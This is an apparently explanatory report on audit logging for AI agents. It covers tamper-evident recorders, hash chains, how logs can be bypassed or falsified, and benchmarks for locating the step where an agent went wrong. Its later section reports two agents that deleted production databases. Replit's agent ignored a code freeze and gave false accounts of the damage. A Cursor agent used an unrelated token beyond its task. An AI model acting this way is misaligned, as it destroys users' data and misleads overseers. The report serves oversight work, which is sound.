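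Some lenders could not keep the full text of a model's reasoning, because the model's supplier may provide only a summary or may forbid customers by contract to store the full version. A law requiring the full text would force these lenders to find another supplier, perhaps one with a less accurate model. Yu's own design lists recording the reasoning as a task and acknowledges that this reduces performance, but the sample code stores little more than the time, the session, the name of the action and any error.

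The opponents have the better argument against a general legal duty to keep reasoning text, but their objections are weaker against keeping it voluntarily as a lead for investigators. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that provide testable evidence. Reasoning text can help an investigator move from such a narrative to a testable explanation. If the 40% limit appears in the text as the deciding factor, the lender can rerun the application with a 45% limit and see whether the outcome changes.

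Recording search results should take priority over recording reasoning text. Search results are shorter, come from outside the model, and would have been enough to expose the lending agent's fault. A lender that does keep reasoning text could apply the safeguards that *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends for detailed logs in general. These include limits on what the logs can be used for, who can see them and how long they are stored, and a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires.

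### What developers disclose and what users can obtain

Existing products fall well short of most of these proposals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. A summary such as "checked the debt ratio against lending policy" would be accurate for the lending agent but would hide its mistake. Twelve of the 30 had no usage monitoring, or notified users only when they reached a usage limit.

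Seven agents published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where the requests came from. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

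Across all 30 agents, 135 of 240 safety fields had no public information. Business workflow agents, the kind of product a lender might buy, had the highest share of missing information, at 66% compared with 44% for chat agents. Staufer and colleagues also note that when a business builds its own agent on a platform, the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model, so neither has a full view of the agent.

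These figures measure what developers disclose, and their actual logging may be better. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, and only four developers gave them substantive comments. Business customers may receive traces that the public documentation does not mention. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it would not include the lending agent.

Even customers with access to logs may find them incomplete. *Template*, an unofficial guide to decision logs for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, explains that the audit entry for a conversation contains an identifier for the transcript but not the full text. In supported cases, administrators can retrieve the text through a separate Microsoft product, whose settings affect whether it captures prompts and responses. A lender that had switched on auditing could therefore discover, after a complaint, that it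 had kept only the transcript's identifier.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, partly to comply with Article 12. Its developers can now trace each call to a language model, but the log identifies only the customer organisation, not the person who oversaw the result. Adding that person's name would require changes to the login and logging systems and could conflict with data privacy. The paper treats the missing name as a legal gap, although the rule it cites covers only remote biometric identification. Even so, a log like this would link the approval at step 11 only to the lender, and an investigator would have to identify the reviewer some other way.

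The people affected by agents usually get the least information about what the agents did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found that many traces exist to help developers reproduce failures or score an agent's performance. A travel-booking agent's log may record a ticket purchase without showing whether the traveller first saw the final fare or the cancellation terms. Several systems the paper examined produced detailed technical records but nothing equivalent for the person whose account or transaction had changed.

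*Right to History* proposes that people who run agents on their own computers should hold a verifiable record of what those agents did. It argues that such a person is the provider, deployer and overseer at once, though under the AI Act someone is a deployer only if they use the system professionally. The proposal would help a person whose own agent misused their files, but not the loan applicant, because the agent that refused the loan runs on someone else's computers.

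### Applying the proposals to the lending agent

The table shows, for each proposal, whether the log would contain the policy text or version number from step 5 and whether it would include more of step 11 than the approval.

| Proposal | Would it expose the outdated policy at step 5? | Would it show whether the reviewer at step 11 examined anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Action ledger (Shavit and colleagues) | Only if it includes search results | No, it covers the agent's actions |
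| Activity logs (*Visibility into AI Agents*) | Only in a version that keeps what tools returned | No, they cover the agent's activity |
| Singapore Consensus | Yes, it asks for tool outputs and the influence of retrieved information | No, its auditability principle concerns the agent |
| Singapore's government framework (IMDA) | Perhaps, if the logged reasoning names the policy | Not for one case, but regular audits could reveal careless approval |
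| Interaction-trace schema (*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*) | Perhaps, if the grounding signals include the policy version | Perhaps, if the checkpoint entry records what the reviewer looked at |
| Sample log (*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*) | Perhaps, through the sources cited in the draft | Only if the reviewer changed something |
| OWASP requirement (*Agentic process evidence*) | Only if the logged parameters include the policy version | No, it shows who approved, when and with what outcome |
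| Auditability requirements (Al-Refai and colleagues) | Yes, if "versioned policies" includes the lender's credit policy | No, they include ways for people to override the agent but not records of their attention |

The Singapore Consensus does best on step 5, and the interaction-trace schema is the most promising for step 11. A lender that wanted answers about both steps would have to combine the two.

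Even a detailed record of the reviewer's behaviour could mislead. Suppose it showed that the reviewer spent four minutes on the application and checked the arithmetic. The screen displayed a ratio of 42% and a limit of 40%, so even a careful reviewer could have approved the refusal. To judge whether the reviewer could have discovered the mistake, an investigator also needs a copy of the screen, which would show whether it gave the policy's date or a link to the current version.

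Recording how long employees spend on each page, and what they click, is also a form of workplace surveillance. A lender could learn much of what it needs without this monitoring by occasionally adding a draft with a known error, such as a refusal based on a withdrawn policy, to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers regularly approved these drafts, the lender would know that the checkpoint was failing.

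## A recorder that reveals altered entries

A lender could follow the most demanding of these proposals and still change its log after an applicant complains, for example by raising the recorded debt ratio so that the refusal looks correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that makes such changes detectable. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts an agent's tool calls and logs each one. It regularly publishes a short code that commits the operator to the entries recorded so far. It combines standard cryptography with a list of fields designed for agents.

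### What an entry contains

Each entry has eight fields. The table shows their values for step 6, in which the lending agent asks an outside company's agent for a fraud check. A hash is a short code that identifies a piece of data.

| Field | What it holds | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Request a fraud check, with the applicant's name, address and income |
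| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | Data-sharing rule, version 3: allowed |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and the prompt they saw | None required |
| Execution | The exact call that ran | The request as sent at 14:03 |
| Effects | What came back or changed | The fraud company accepted the request |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent used, with their hashes, and the environment it ran in | Application form, credit file and payslips; live system |
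| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The lending agent and its fraud-check connector |
| Delegation provenance | Who asked whom, the event that led to the request, and the authority passed on | The lending agent asks the fraud agent to score this application and do nothing else |

Because the entry records intent and execution separately, it would show if the model proposed sending a name and address but the connector sent the whole credit file. The delegation field can link two companies' logs. The fraud company would store the hash of the lender's entry in its own log, so an investigator could match the fraud company's work to the lender's request.

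This design would also keep evidence that many other proposals miss. The effects field for step 5 would hold the outdated policy text, and the approval field for step 11 would hold the prompt the reviewer saw. The recorder leaves out reasoning text.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The Flight Recorder uses a common hash function, SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, but even a small change gives a completely different one. The recorder therefore has to write equal events the same way, because "42" and "42.0" would have different hashes. It does this with a binary format that has a fixed order for fields and a single way of writing each number.

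In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. A toy hash function is enough to show the effect. Add the number in an entry to the previous hash, multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits. Suppose the lender's log has only three entries:

| Entry | Number | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5: limit found | 40 | 00 | 7 × (40 + 0) = 280 | 80 |
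| Step 8: debt ratio | 42 | 80 | 7 × (42 + 80) = 854 | 54 |
| Step 12: refusal sent | 12 | 54 | 7 × (12 + 54) = 462 | 62 |

After the complaint, an employee changes the ratio from 42 to 47, which would justify the refusal even under the correct limit of 45%. That entry's hash is now 89, because 7 × (47 + 80) = 889. But the refusal entry still contains the old hash, 54, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

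The employee could then replace the 54 with 89. The hash of the refusal entry would become 07, because 7 × (12 + 89) = 707, and since no entry follows it, the chain would be consistent again. The change could then be detected only if someone outside the employee's control had kept the original final hash, 62.

Real hash functions have the same weakness. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a chain contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every link. The last entry, which often holds the final result, is especially exposed because no later entry protects it. The software in *Bounded Loops* therefore reports the latest hash whenever a run ends, so that someone else can keep it.

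SHA-256 does prevent a simpler trick, replacing an entry with a false one that has the same hash. The toy function has only 100 possible results, and a ratio of 142 would give the same hash as 42. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a false entry.

### Merkle trees and published roots

*Right to History* notes that checking a plain chain means working through all the earlier entries. Most of those would concern other applicants. A Merkle tree allows checking one entry on its own. The Flight Recorder collects a batch of entries, 100 in the main tests, and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, called the root, remains.

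With four entries A, B, C and D, the calculation is

AB = H(H(A) ‖ H(B)), CD = H(H(C) ‖ H(D)), root = H(AB ‖ CD),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two codes together. To prove that B belongs to the batch, the lender supplies B, the hash of A, and CD. An auditor hashes B, combines the result with the hash of A to get AB, combines that with CD, and compares the answer with the root. The auditor never sees A, C or D. For a batch of 100 entries, the proof needs only seven hashes.

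The recorder then links each batch to the one before:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}).

M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and R_t is the code the recorder publishes for that batch. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's code no longer matches. The recorder publishes R_t on a blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain jointly and that is very hard to alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this step anchoring. The published record includes the time and the publisher's address but no information about applicants.

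### Disclosing one payload

A batch of 100 events would cover about eight loan applications, so an auditor investigating one refusal should not be able to read everything in it. The recorder therefore encrypts each payload and stores it outside the chain. The chain holds a short record of each event, including its time, the tool's name and the payload's hash.

The recorder encrypts each payload with its own key, using a standard function called HKDF to derive keys in two stages:

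K_t = HKDF(master secret, batch t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event i)

Nobody can reverse this calculation, so if the lender gives an auditor the twelve keys for one application, the auditor can decrypt those payloads but cannot work out the keys to any others. The auditor hashes each decrypted payload, compares the result with the hash in the chain, and then checks that entry against the published root.

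This protection depends on the lender's cooperation. If a court orders the lender to hand over the batch key K_t, the court can open all 100 payloads. It is also hard to erase a payload by destroying its key, because the lender could derive the key again from the batch key, and the batch key from the master secret. Deleting the encrypted payload itself may be simpler, if the lender can find every backup.

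### How much time recording takes

To measure the cost, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial runs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls, including file edits, database queries, approvals and delegations. They repeated the measurements 30 times on one computer, adding one layer of the recorder at a time. These are the results for 10,000 events, in microseconds (millionths of a second):

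| Version | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 30.7 | 272 |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 | 10.0 | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 76.8 | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 4,067.6 | 512 |
| With anchoring | 47.6 | 30,020.9 | 512 |

The version with eight fields is faster than the plain log because its binary format is quicker to write. The paper describes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry as the full system's added overhead, but the table shows that these are totals. The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to the plain log's figures. Logging the lending agent's twelve events would take about 0.6 milliseconds and 6 kilobytes. Storing documents such as payslips would take much more space.

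Every hundredth event takes far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder closes the batch and prepares it for publication. A finished product could publish the batch in the background.

The only real data came from five recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with 38 events in total. A plain log took 2.4 microseconds per event, and the full recorder added about 14 more. The runs contained no approvals or delegations, so the researchers tested the fields that record them only on artificial data.

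Other systems show that the choice of storage matters more than the hashing.

| System | How it stores an entry | Time per entry |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Hash chain on a single processor core | 0.022 ms |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain with Merkle trees and anchoring | 0.048 ms |
| Persona–Execution Separation, test version | Hash chain in memory | 0.04–0.06 ms |
| Persona–Execution Separation, pilot product | Database | 6.34–8.87 ms |
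| Oathpost | Database, saved to disk before the agent may act | About 13 ms |

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) reports that the library takes 22.42 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add an item to an ordinary list. Recording takes 93 times as long, but the ratio is that large only because adding to a list takes almost no time. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, so a lender could recheck its whole log every night.

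Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, studied a design that separates an agent's instructions and tone, which staff often edit, from its audited actions. In a pilot product for financial institutions, writing an audit entry took more than 100 times as long as in the in-memory test. But because the runs lasted about a minute, all the controls together, including permission checks and screening for sensitive data, took less than 0.2% of each run, not counting time spent waiting for human approval.

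*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, which decides whether each tool call may go ahead and saves a record before it answers. When Oathpost is not busy, saving takes about 45% of the time per decision. On a laptop, it handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99% of them within half a second. If each of the lending agent's steps needed a decision, Oathpost could handle almost five applications a second. That is plenty for most lenders, but the limit could slow down a trading system.

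### Which changes the recorder detects

Bindschaedler and colleagues also altered a log of 10,000 events in four ways. They made each change at ten positions, eight spread through the log plus the last two entries.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
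| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain's detection rate was 90% because it missed changes at one position out of ten, the final entry, which records the refusal letter in the lending agent's log. The rate could be much lower in practice because an attacker can choose which entry to change.

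The Merkle tree protects the final entry because the root of the batch depends on that entry. This protection begins only when the recorder closes the batch, so a running agent's newest entries are still exposed. A Merkle tree also contains no secret, so a lender with full control of its own storage could alter an entry and recalculate the tree. Publishing the roots prevents the lender from doing this unnoticed.

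Nakrani reports that AuditWeave detected all 2,000 random changes in its tests, including 500 deletions. Deleting only the last entry would leave a shorter chain that still verifies, so none of the 500 can have been of that kind unless AuditWeave also stores the log's length. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage can recalculate the whole chain, and leaves publishing the hashes outside that storage for future work.

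Keeping two versions of the log is the hardest change to detect. A lender might show one to the regulator and the other to the applicant's lawyer, and each would be internally consistent. The recorder makes this detectable because only one version can match the published root.

Publication can be cheap, depending on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 100 publications on a test network and projected the cost using assumed prices. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At twelve events per application, $2.30 would cover more than 8,000 applications. At one event a second, each batch stays open for 100 seconds, and an intruder could change it without trace in that time. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the low-cost network to $22.95.

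### Searching the records

The eight fields also make relevant entries easier to find. In an artificial case where a malicious document had misled an agent, a text search for rule checks returned 79 matches and one for delegations returned 13, but only one match in each search was relevant. Searching the structured fields returned only relevant results for both.

The researchers planted the faults and wrote the queries themselves, and they compared the recorder only with plain text logs. The improvement comes from the fields, not the cryptography, so an ordinary database with the same fields should do equally well. The fields could still be very useful to the lender. Once it had found the outdated policy in one application, it could search for that document's hash and find every other applicant the agent had judged by it.

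### Actions that leave no entry

None of these methods can detect an action that nobody recorded. The Flight Recorder aims only for integrity, which means that recorded entries have not changed. It does not aim for completeness, which would require an entry for every relevant action. If step 6 bypassed the recorder, it would leave no entry and the log would still pass every check. The published codes reveal when a batch is missing, but not when an event is missing from a batch.

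Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log kept only by the party under audit cannot show whether an action was left out. An agent that sends three authorised e-mails and logs them all produces the same log as one that also sends a fourth, unauthorised e-mail and omits it. No examination of the log alone can tell the two cases apart, even if the log is signed or an outsider holds copies of its hashes. In Zhao's constructed example, a signed log lists three e-mails but the company's mail server lists four. Even then, the agent may not have sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account.

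Entries can also go missing by accident. Shaw crashed a database that was set to confirm each entry before saving it to disk. In five runs, seven decisions that the agent had already received disappeared from the log, and every chain still verified. When the database saved each entry before confirming it, no decisions were missing in 70 runs, 65 of which included a deliberate fault. But 287 requests left a recorded decision and got no answer, so an entry that authorises an action does not prove that the action took place. For example, a lender's log could show permission to send a letter that was never sent.

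Software that runs agents can also leave actions out of the log in normal use. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that SWE-agent sometimes rejected a model's reply, for example because it contained several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. A hash chain would not detect these omissions because it protects only entries that were recorded.

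False entries are no easier to detect. When Dai and colleagues made another coding agent's software omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, its hash chain passed verification in all 28. Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept that if an intruder takes over the computer, the recorder can protect entries written before the takeover, but later ones may be false.

A second record, kept by someone else, can reveal both problems. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the agent's software and its model, and compared it with the agent's own log. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the services an agent calls, such as a credit bureau, issue signed receipts. Each receipt can be verified, but some may still be missing, so the paper suggests sending receipts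 to several independent logs.

A method that biologists use to count animals may also help estimate how many actions no log recorded. If two logs have few entries in common, many other actions are probably missing from both. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 test runs when the method used a record of the end state as well as the two logs, but in only 10 when it used the logs alone. A lender would probably need a similar record, such as a list of the letters that actually went out.

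Another approach is to make the recorder hard to bypass. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that tools accept requests only from a checkpoint that logs them. The lending agent could then not reach the credit bureau without leaving an entry. The system is still under construction and has no test results.

An entry can also lack the details needed to reconstruct an action, so Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and whether each entry has enough fields to be useful.

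Lost payloads create a similar gap. If the lender loses the policy text from step 5, the hash shows that a payload existed but cannot be used to recreate it. If a copy survives in the lender's register of old policies, the lender could identify it by hashing each policy and comparing the result with the recorded hash.

### When a blockchain adds nothing

A lender that mainly wants to stop its own staff from rewriting logs can keep a hash chain in write-once storage instead of using a blockchain. This storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues agree that this setup is enough for internal audits. The storage can also preserve the payloads, which publishing a hash does not do. However, an outsider has to trust whoever runs the storage.

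A trusted timestamp reduces that dependence. The lender sends the hash of its log to an independent service, which signs the hash together with the time. If someone changes the log later, its hash will no longer match the signed one. According to Racioppi, EU law presumes the integrity of data with a "qualified" timestamp, one from a provider that meets certain legal requirements. An applicant who challenges the refusal in an EU court would not need to have agreed to the service beforehand, so a blockchain would add little.

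Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. Two companies in different countries might be in this position after one company's agent harmed the other. But the lender and the fraud company presumably have a contract, which could name a timestamp service. Even with a blockchain, the parties need some agreement, because an auditor has to know which address on it belongs to the lender's recorder. The paper did not test timestamps or write-once storage, so its results do not show that a blockchain works better than either.

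A blockchain does offer better protection than a timestamp service against a lender that keeps two versions of its log. A timestamp service will sign any hash it receives, so the lender could have both versions signed and choose between them later. The Flight Recorder accepts only the earliest publication for each batch. But the lender would have to prepare the false version before it knew which applicant would complain. This seems unlikely for an ordinary loan, but more plausible for a company that expects a particular transaction to end in court.

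Timestamps and blockchain publications rely on digital signatures, which may have to remain secure for many years. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, so a lender that keeps records for a long time should ask its timestamp service when the service will adopt them.

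For a single refusal, an even simpler option is for the lender to print the hash of steps 1 to 11 in the letter it sends at step 12. The applicant would then have the equivalent of the 62 in the toy example, and the lender would risk the applicant finding out if it changed any of those eleven entries.

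## Deleted databases and the search for the step that went wrong

Hashes and timestamps can show that nobody has altered a log, but an investigator still has to find the step that went wrong. Two accidents in which coding agents deleted live databases show how hard this is without a full record. Both agents later wrote detailed admissions of fault, parts of which were false or impossible to check.

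### The Replit deletion, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. According to SaaStr, the app's database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the database anyway.

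The agent could do this because the app had only one database. As heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* explains, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it.

The best evidence of the order of events is the agent's messages in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. The agent first reported that the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. It later wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without permission after seeing the empty database. It had expected the command to be safe because Drizzle, the database tool, had reported "No changes detected". In another message, it took the blame for destroying all the production data.

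These messages are inconsistent. If the database was already empty when the agent ran that command, something else had emptied it. A command of this type normally updates a database's structure to match the code, so it should do nothing if there are no changes to make. An earlier command or an automated test may have deleted the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a test without deleting a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted production data, but the quoted post does not identify the command.

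The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, said that rollbacks covered database changes, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account.

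Replit has since separated the development and production databases, and it now tells customers in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. However, if the agent deletes a column or table from the development database, the deletion reaches production when the user publishes the app.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database to an agent built into the coding tool Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes this sequence:

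1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into credentials that did not match.
3. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
4. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
5. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume.
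6. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's own article, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company did offer narrower tokens, but this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those requests too.

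Both companies published the text of the request, so nobody disputes which action destroyed the data. The request contains a web address, the token and the instruction to delete one volume. Nothing in it identifies the sender as an agent, and Railway's system treated it like a command from a person or an automated script. Railway's records could therefore show when the deletion happened and which token authorised it, but evidence that an agent was responsible had to come from PocketOS.

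In this case, Crane mistakenly believed that the recent backups had disappeared with the volume, though the agent had not told him so, and he restored a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway later recovered all the data.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of code, and concluded that it had violated every principle it had been given. The quoted rule did not strictly apply, because deleting a volume is not a git command.

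### What a complete record would have added

Crane calls the agent's reply the agent "on the record". A record made during the run would be better evidence, because the agent wrote its reply only after Crane asked for one. The table compares the two agents' main claims with the published evidence.

| What the agent wrote | What the published evidence shows | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|
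| Replit: a rollback was impossible | False, because the rollback worked | Replit's list of saved versions |
| Replit: it had destroyed months of work | Doubtful, because SaaStr describes nine days of work | The project's version history |
| Replit: its database command destroyed the data | Uncertain, because the database had appeared empty beforehand | The database's own log of commands, with times |
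| Replit: it "panicked" | Impossible to check | Probably nothing |
| PocketOS: it did not read Railway's documentation | Unconfirmed, because Crane's account includes no log of the run | A log of the pages and files it opened |
| PocketOS: it assumed the deletion would affect only staging | Impossible to check | Reasoning text from before the request, if that text was faithful |

For PocketOS, the most useful missing entry is how the agent obtained the volume's identifier. The agent wrote about deleting "a staging volume", while Crane and Railway describe a production volume. Perhaps staging and production shared one volume, or perhaps the agent picked the wrong volume. PocketOS would fix the first problem by separating its environments and the second by controlling how agents choose a target. It could tell which fix it needed from a log of the agent's searches and their results.

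Even a complete log of the run would omit some causes. Crane created the token before the agent started work, and Railway had already decided that such requests would take effect immediately. An investigator would also need the token's creation record and Railway's settings on that day.

### The definition of the decisive step

An investigator who starts from the missing database can easily find the command that deleted it. It is harder to identify the earlier step that made the deletion likely. Candidates include the agent's search for a token and its decision to fix mismatched credentials by deleting storage.

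Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition of what such an investigator is looking for. The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake that agent i made at step t corrected. The earlier steps stay the same and the later ones adjust. A mistake is decisive if

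Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the one with the smallest t is the decisive step. A run can also contain mistakes that do not meet it, because correcting them would have made no difference.

### How well models find the step

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find decisive steps automatically. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. An algorithm designed most of the systems, and their runs had at most ten steps. The rest of the runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five agents and logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

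The researchers gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped when it judged that a mistake had occurred. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake until one step remained. The table averages the results with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

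| Method | Right agent, algorithm-designed | Right agent, hand-designed | Right step, algorithm-designed | Right step, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Across both types of system, the best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step that went wrong was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing.

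One reason for the gap is that there are more steps than agents to choose from. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. A model can often guess the responsible agent from the general course of a run, for example if the web-browsing agent keeps failing to find anything. Naming the decisive step is also a harder kind of judgement, because the model has to work out what would have happened after each possible correction, which the log doesn't show.

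A model that reads the whole log at once tends to miss details when the log is long, while one that stops at the first apparent mistake does not process the later steps that would show whether the mistake mattered. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on the hand-designed system to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

People find the task difficult too. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the agent had missed the information or the site had never contained it. An investigator with only the log could not tell the difference, which is another reason to keep search results.

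Approximate answers were more useful. When the model read a whole log from the hand-designed system, its answer was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. An answer that close would save an investigator a lot of reading in a log of 100 steps, but it would hardly narrow the search among the lending agent's twelve steps. All three methods also identified which of the hand-designed system's agents caused the most failures overall.

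*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a broader test in which models had to find and classify every error in a trace. The 148 traces contain 841 errors and come from agents that searched for information or fixed software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly located and categorized 18% of the errors in the search traces and 5% of those in the software traces. Some traces were several times longer than the models could read, and three of the eight models could not process the software traces at all.

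TRAIL also shows that finding an error is different from explaining a failure. Its traces contain almost six errors each on average, and 42% of the errors involve bad formatting or ignored instructions. Many of those probably had little effect on the result.

### Results from 2026

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, and newer methods do better, but they still miss the decisive step more often than they find it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents a method that looks for evidence of each error and traces its effects through the rest of the run. The method found the exact step in 34.1% of cases on average, more than any other method tested, while asking the same underlying model directly gave 25.7%. These runs differ from those in Who&When, so the increase from 14.2% does not measure progress precisely. Results also vary widely between tasks. With one component removed, the method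 found the step in 46% of runs from a customer service test but only 16% of runs from a software test.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that such scores can easily mislead. It compared a GPT-4o judge with a rule that always chooses the middle of the trace. On 143 TRAIL traces, the rule found the labelled step in 10% of search traces and 3% of software traces, while the judge never found it. GPT-4o is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but any new method should at least beat a guess based on position.

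Better test data may help. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) uses, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed. This gives firmer evidence of the cause than an expert's reading of a log. But a planted error may be easier to isolate than the overlapping mistakes in a natural failure, and according to *DeFA* (2026), some Who&When Pro runs still have more than one acceptable answer. The Traverse benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead uses long runs that failed naturally, in which people have checked where the first mistake occurred.

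### Testing the definition on the lending agent

Step 5 is the decisive step in the lending agent's run. If the search had returned the current policy, the 42% ratio would have been within the 45% limit. But the agent could also have found the new limit at step 9 by searching for policy updates as well as exceptions, and the reviewer could have checked the policy's date at step 11. Correcting any of these steps would have prevented the refusal, so step 5 is decisive under the definition only because it came first.

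The decisive step need not be the first mistake. Suppose the agent in the example had also misread the applicant's income at step 4 as €2,900. The ratio would have been 43.4%, still within the correct limit. Traverse would label step 4, because its labels mark the first mistake. But correcting only the income would not have helped, because the ratio would still have been 42%, above the outdated 40% limit. The decisive step is therefore still step 5.

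This result depends on how the later steps change after a correction. Zhang and colleagues write that these steps change "to ensure correctness". If that phrase is taken literally, correcting step 4 would also repair the search at step 5, and the harmless misreading would count as decisive. The definition makes more sense if later steps change only in response to the correction.

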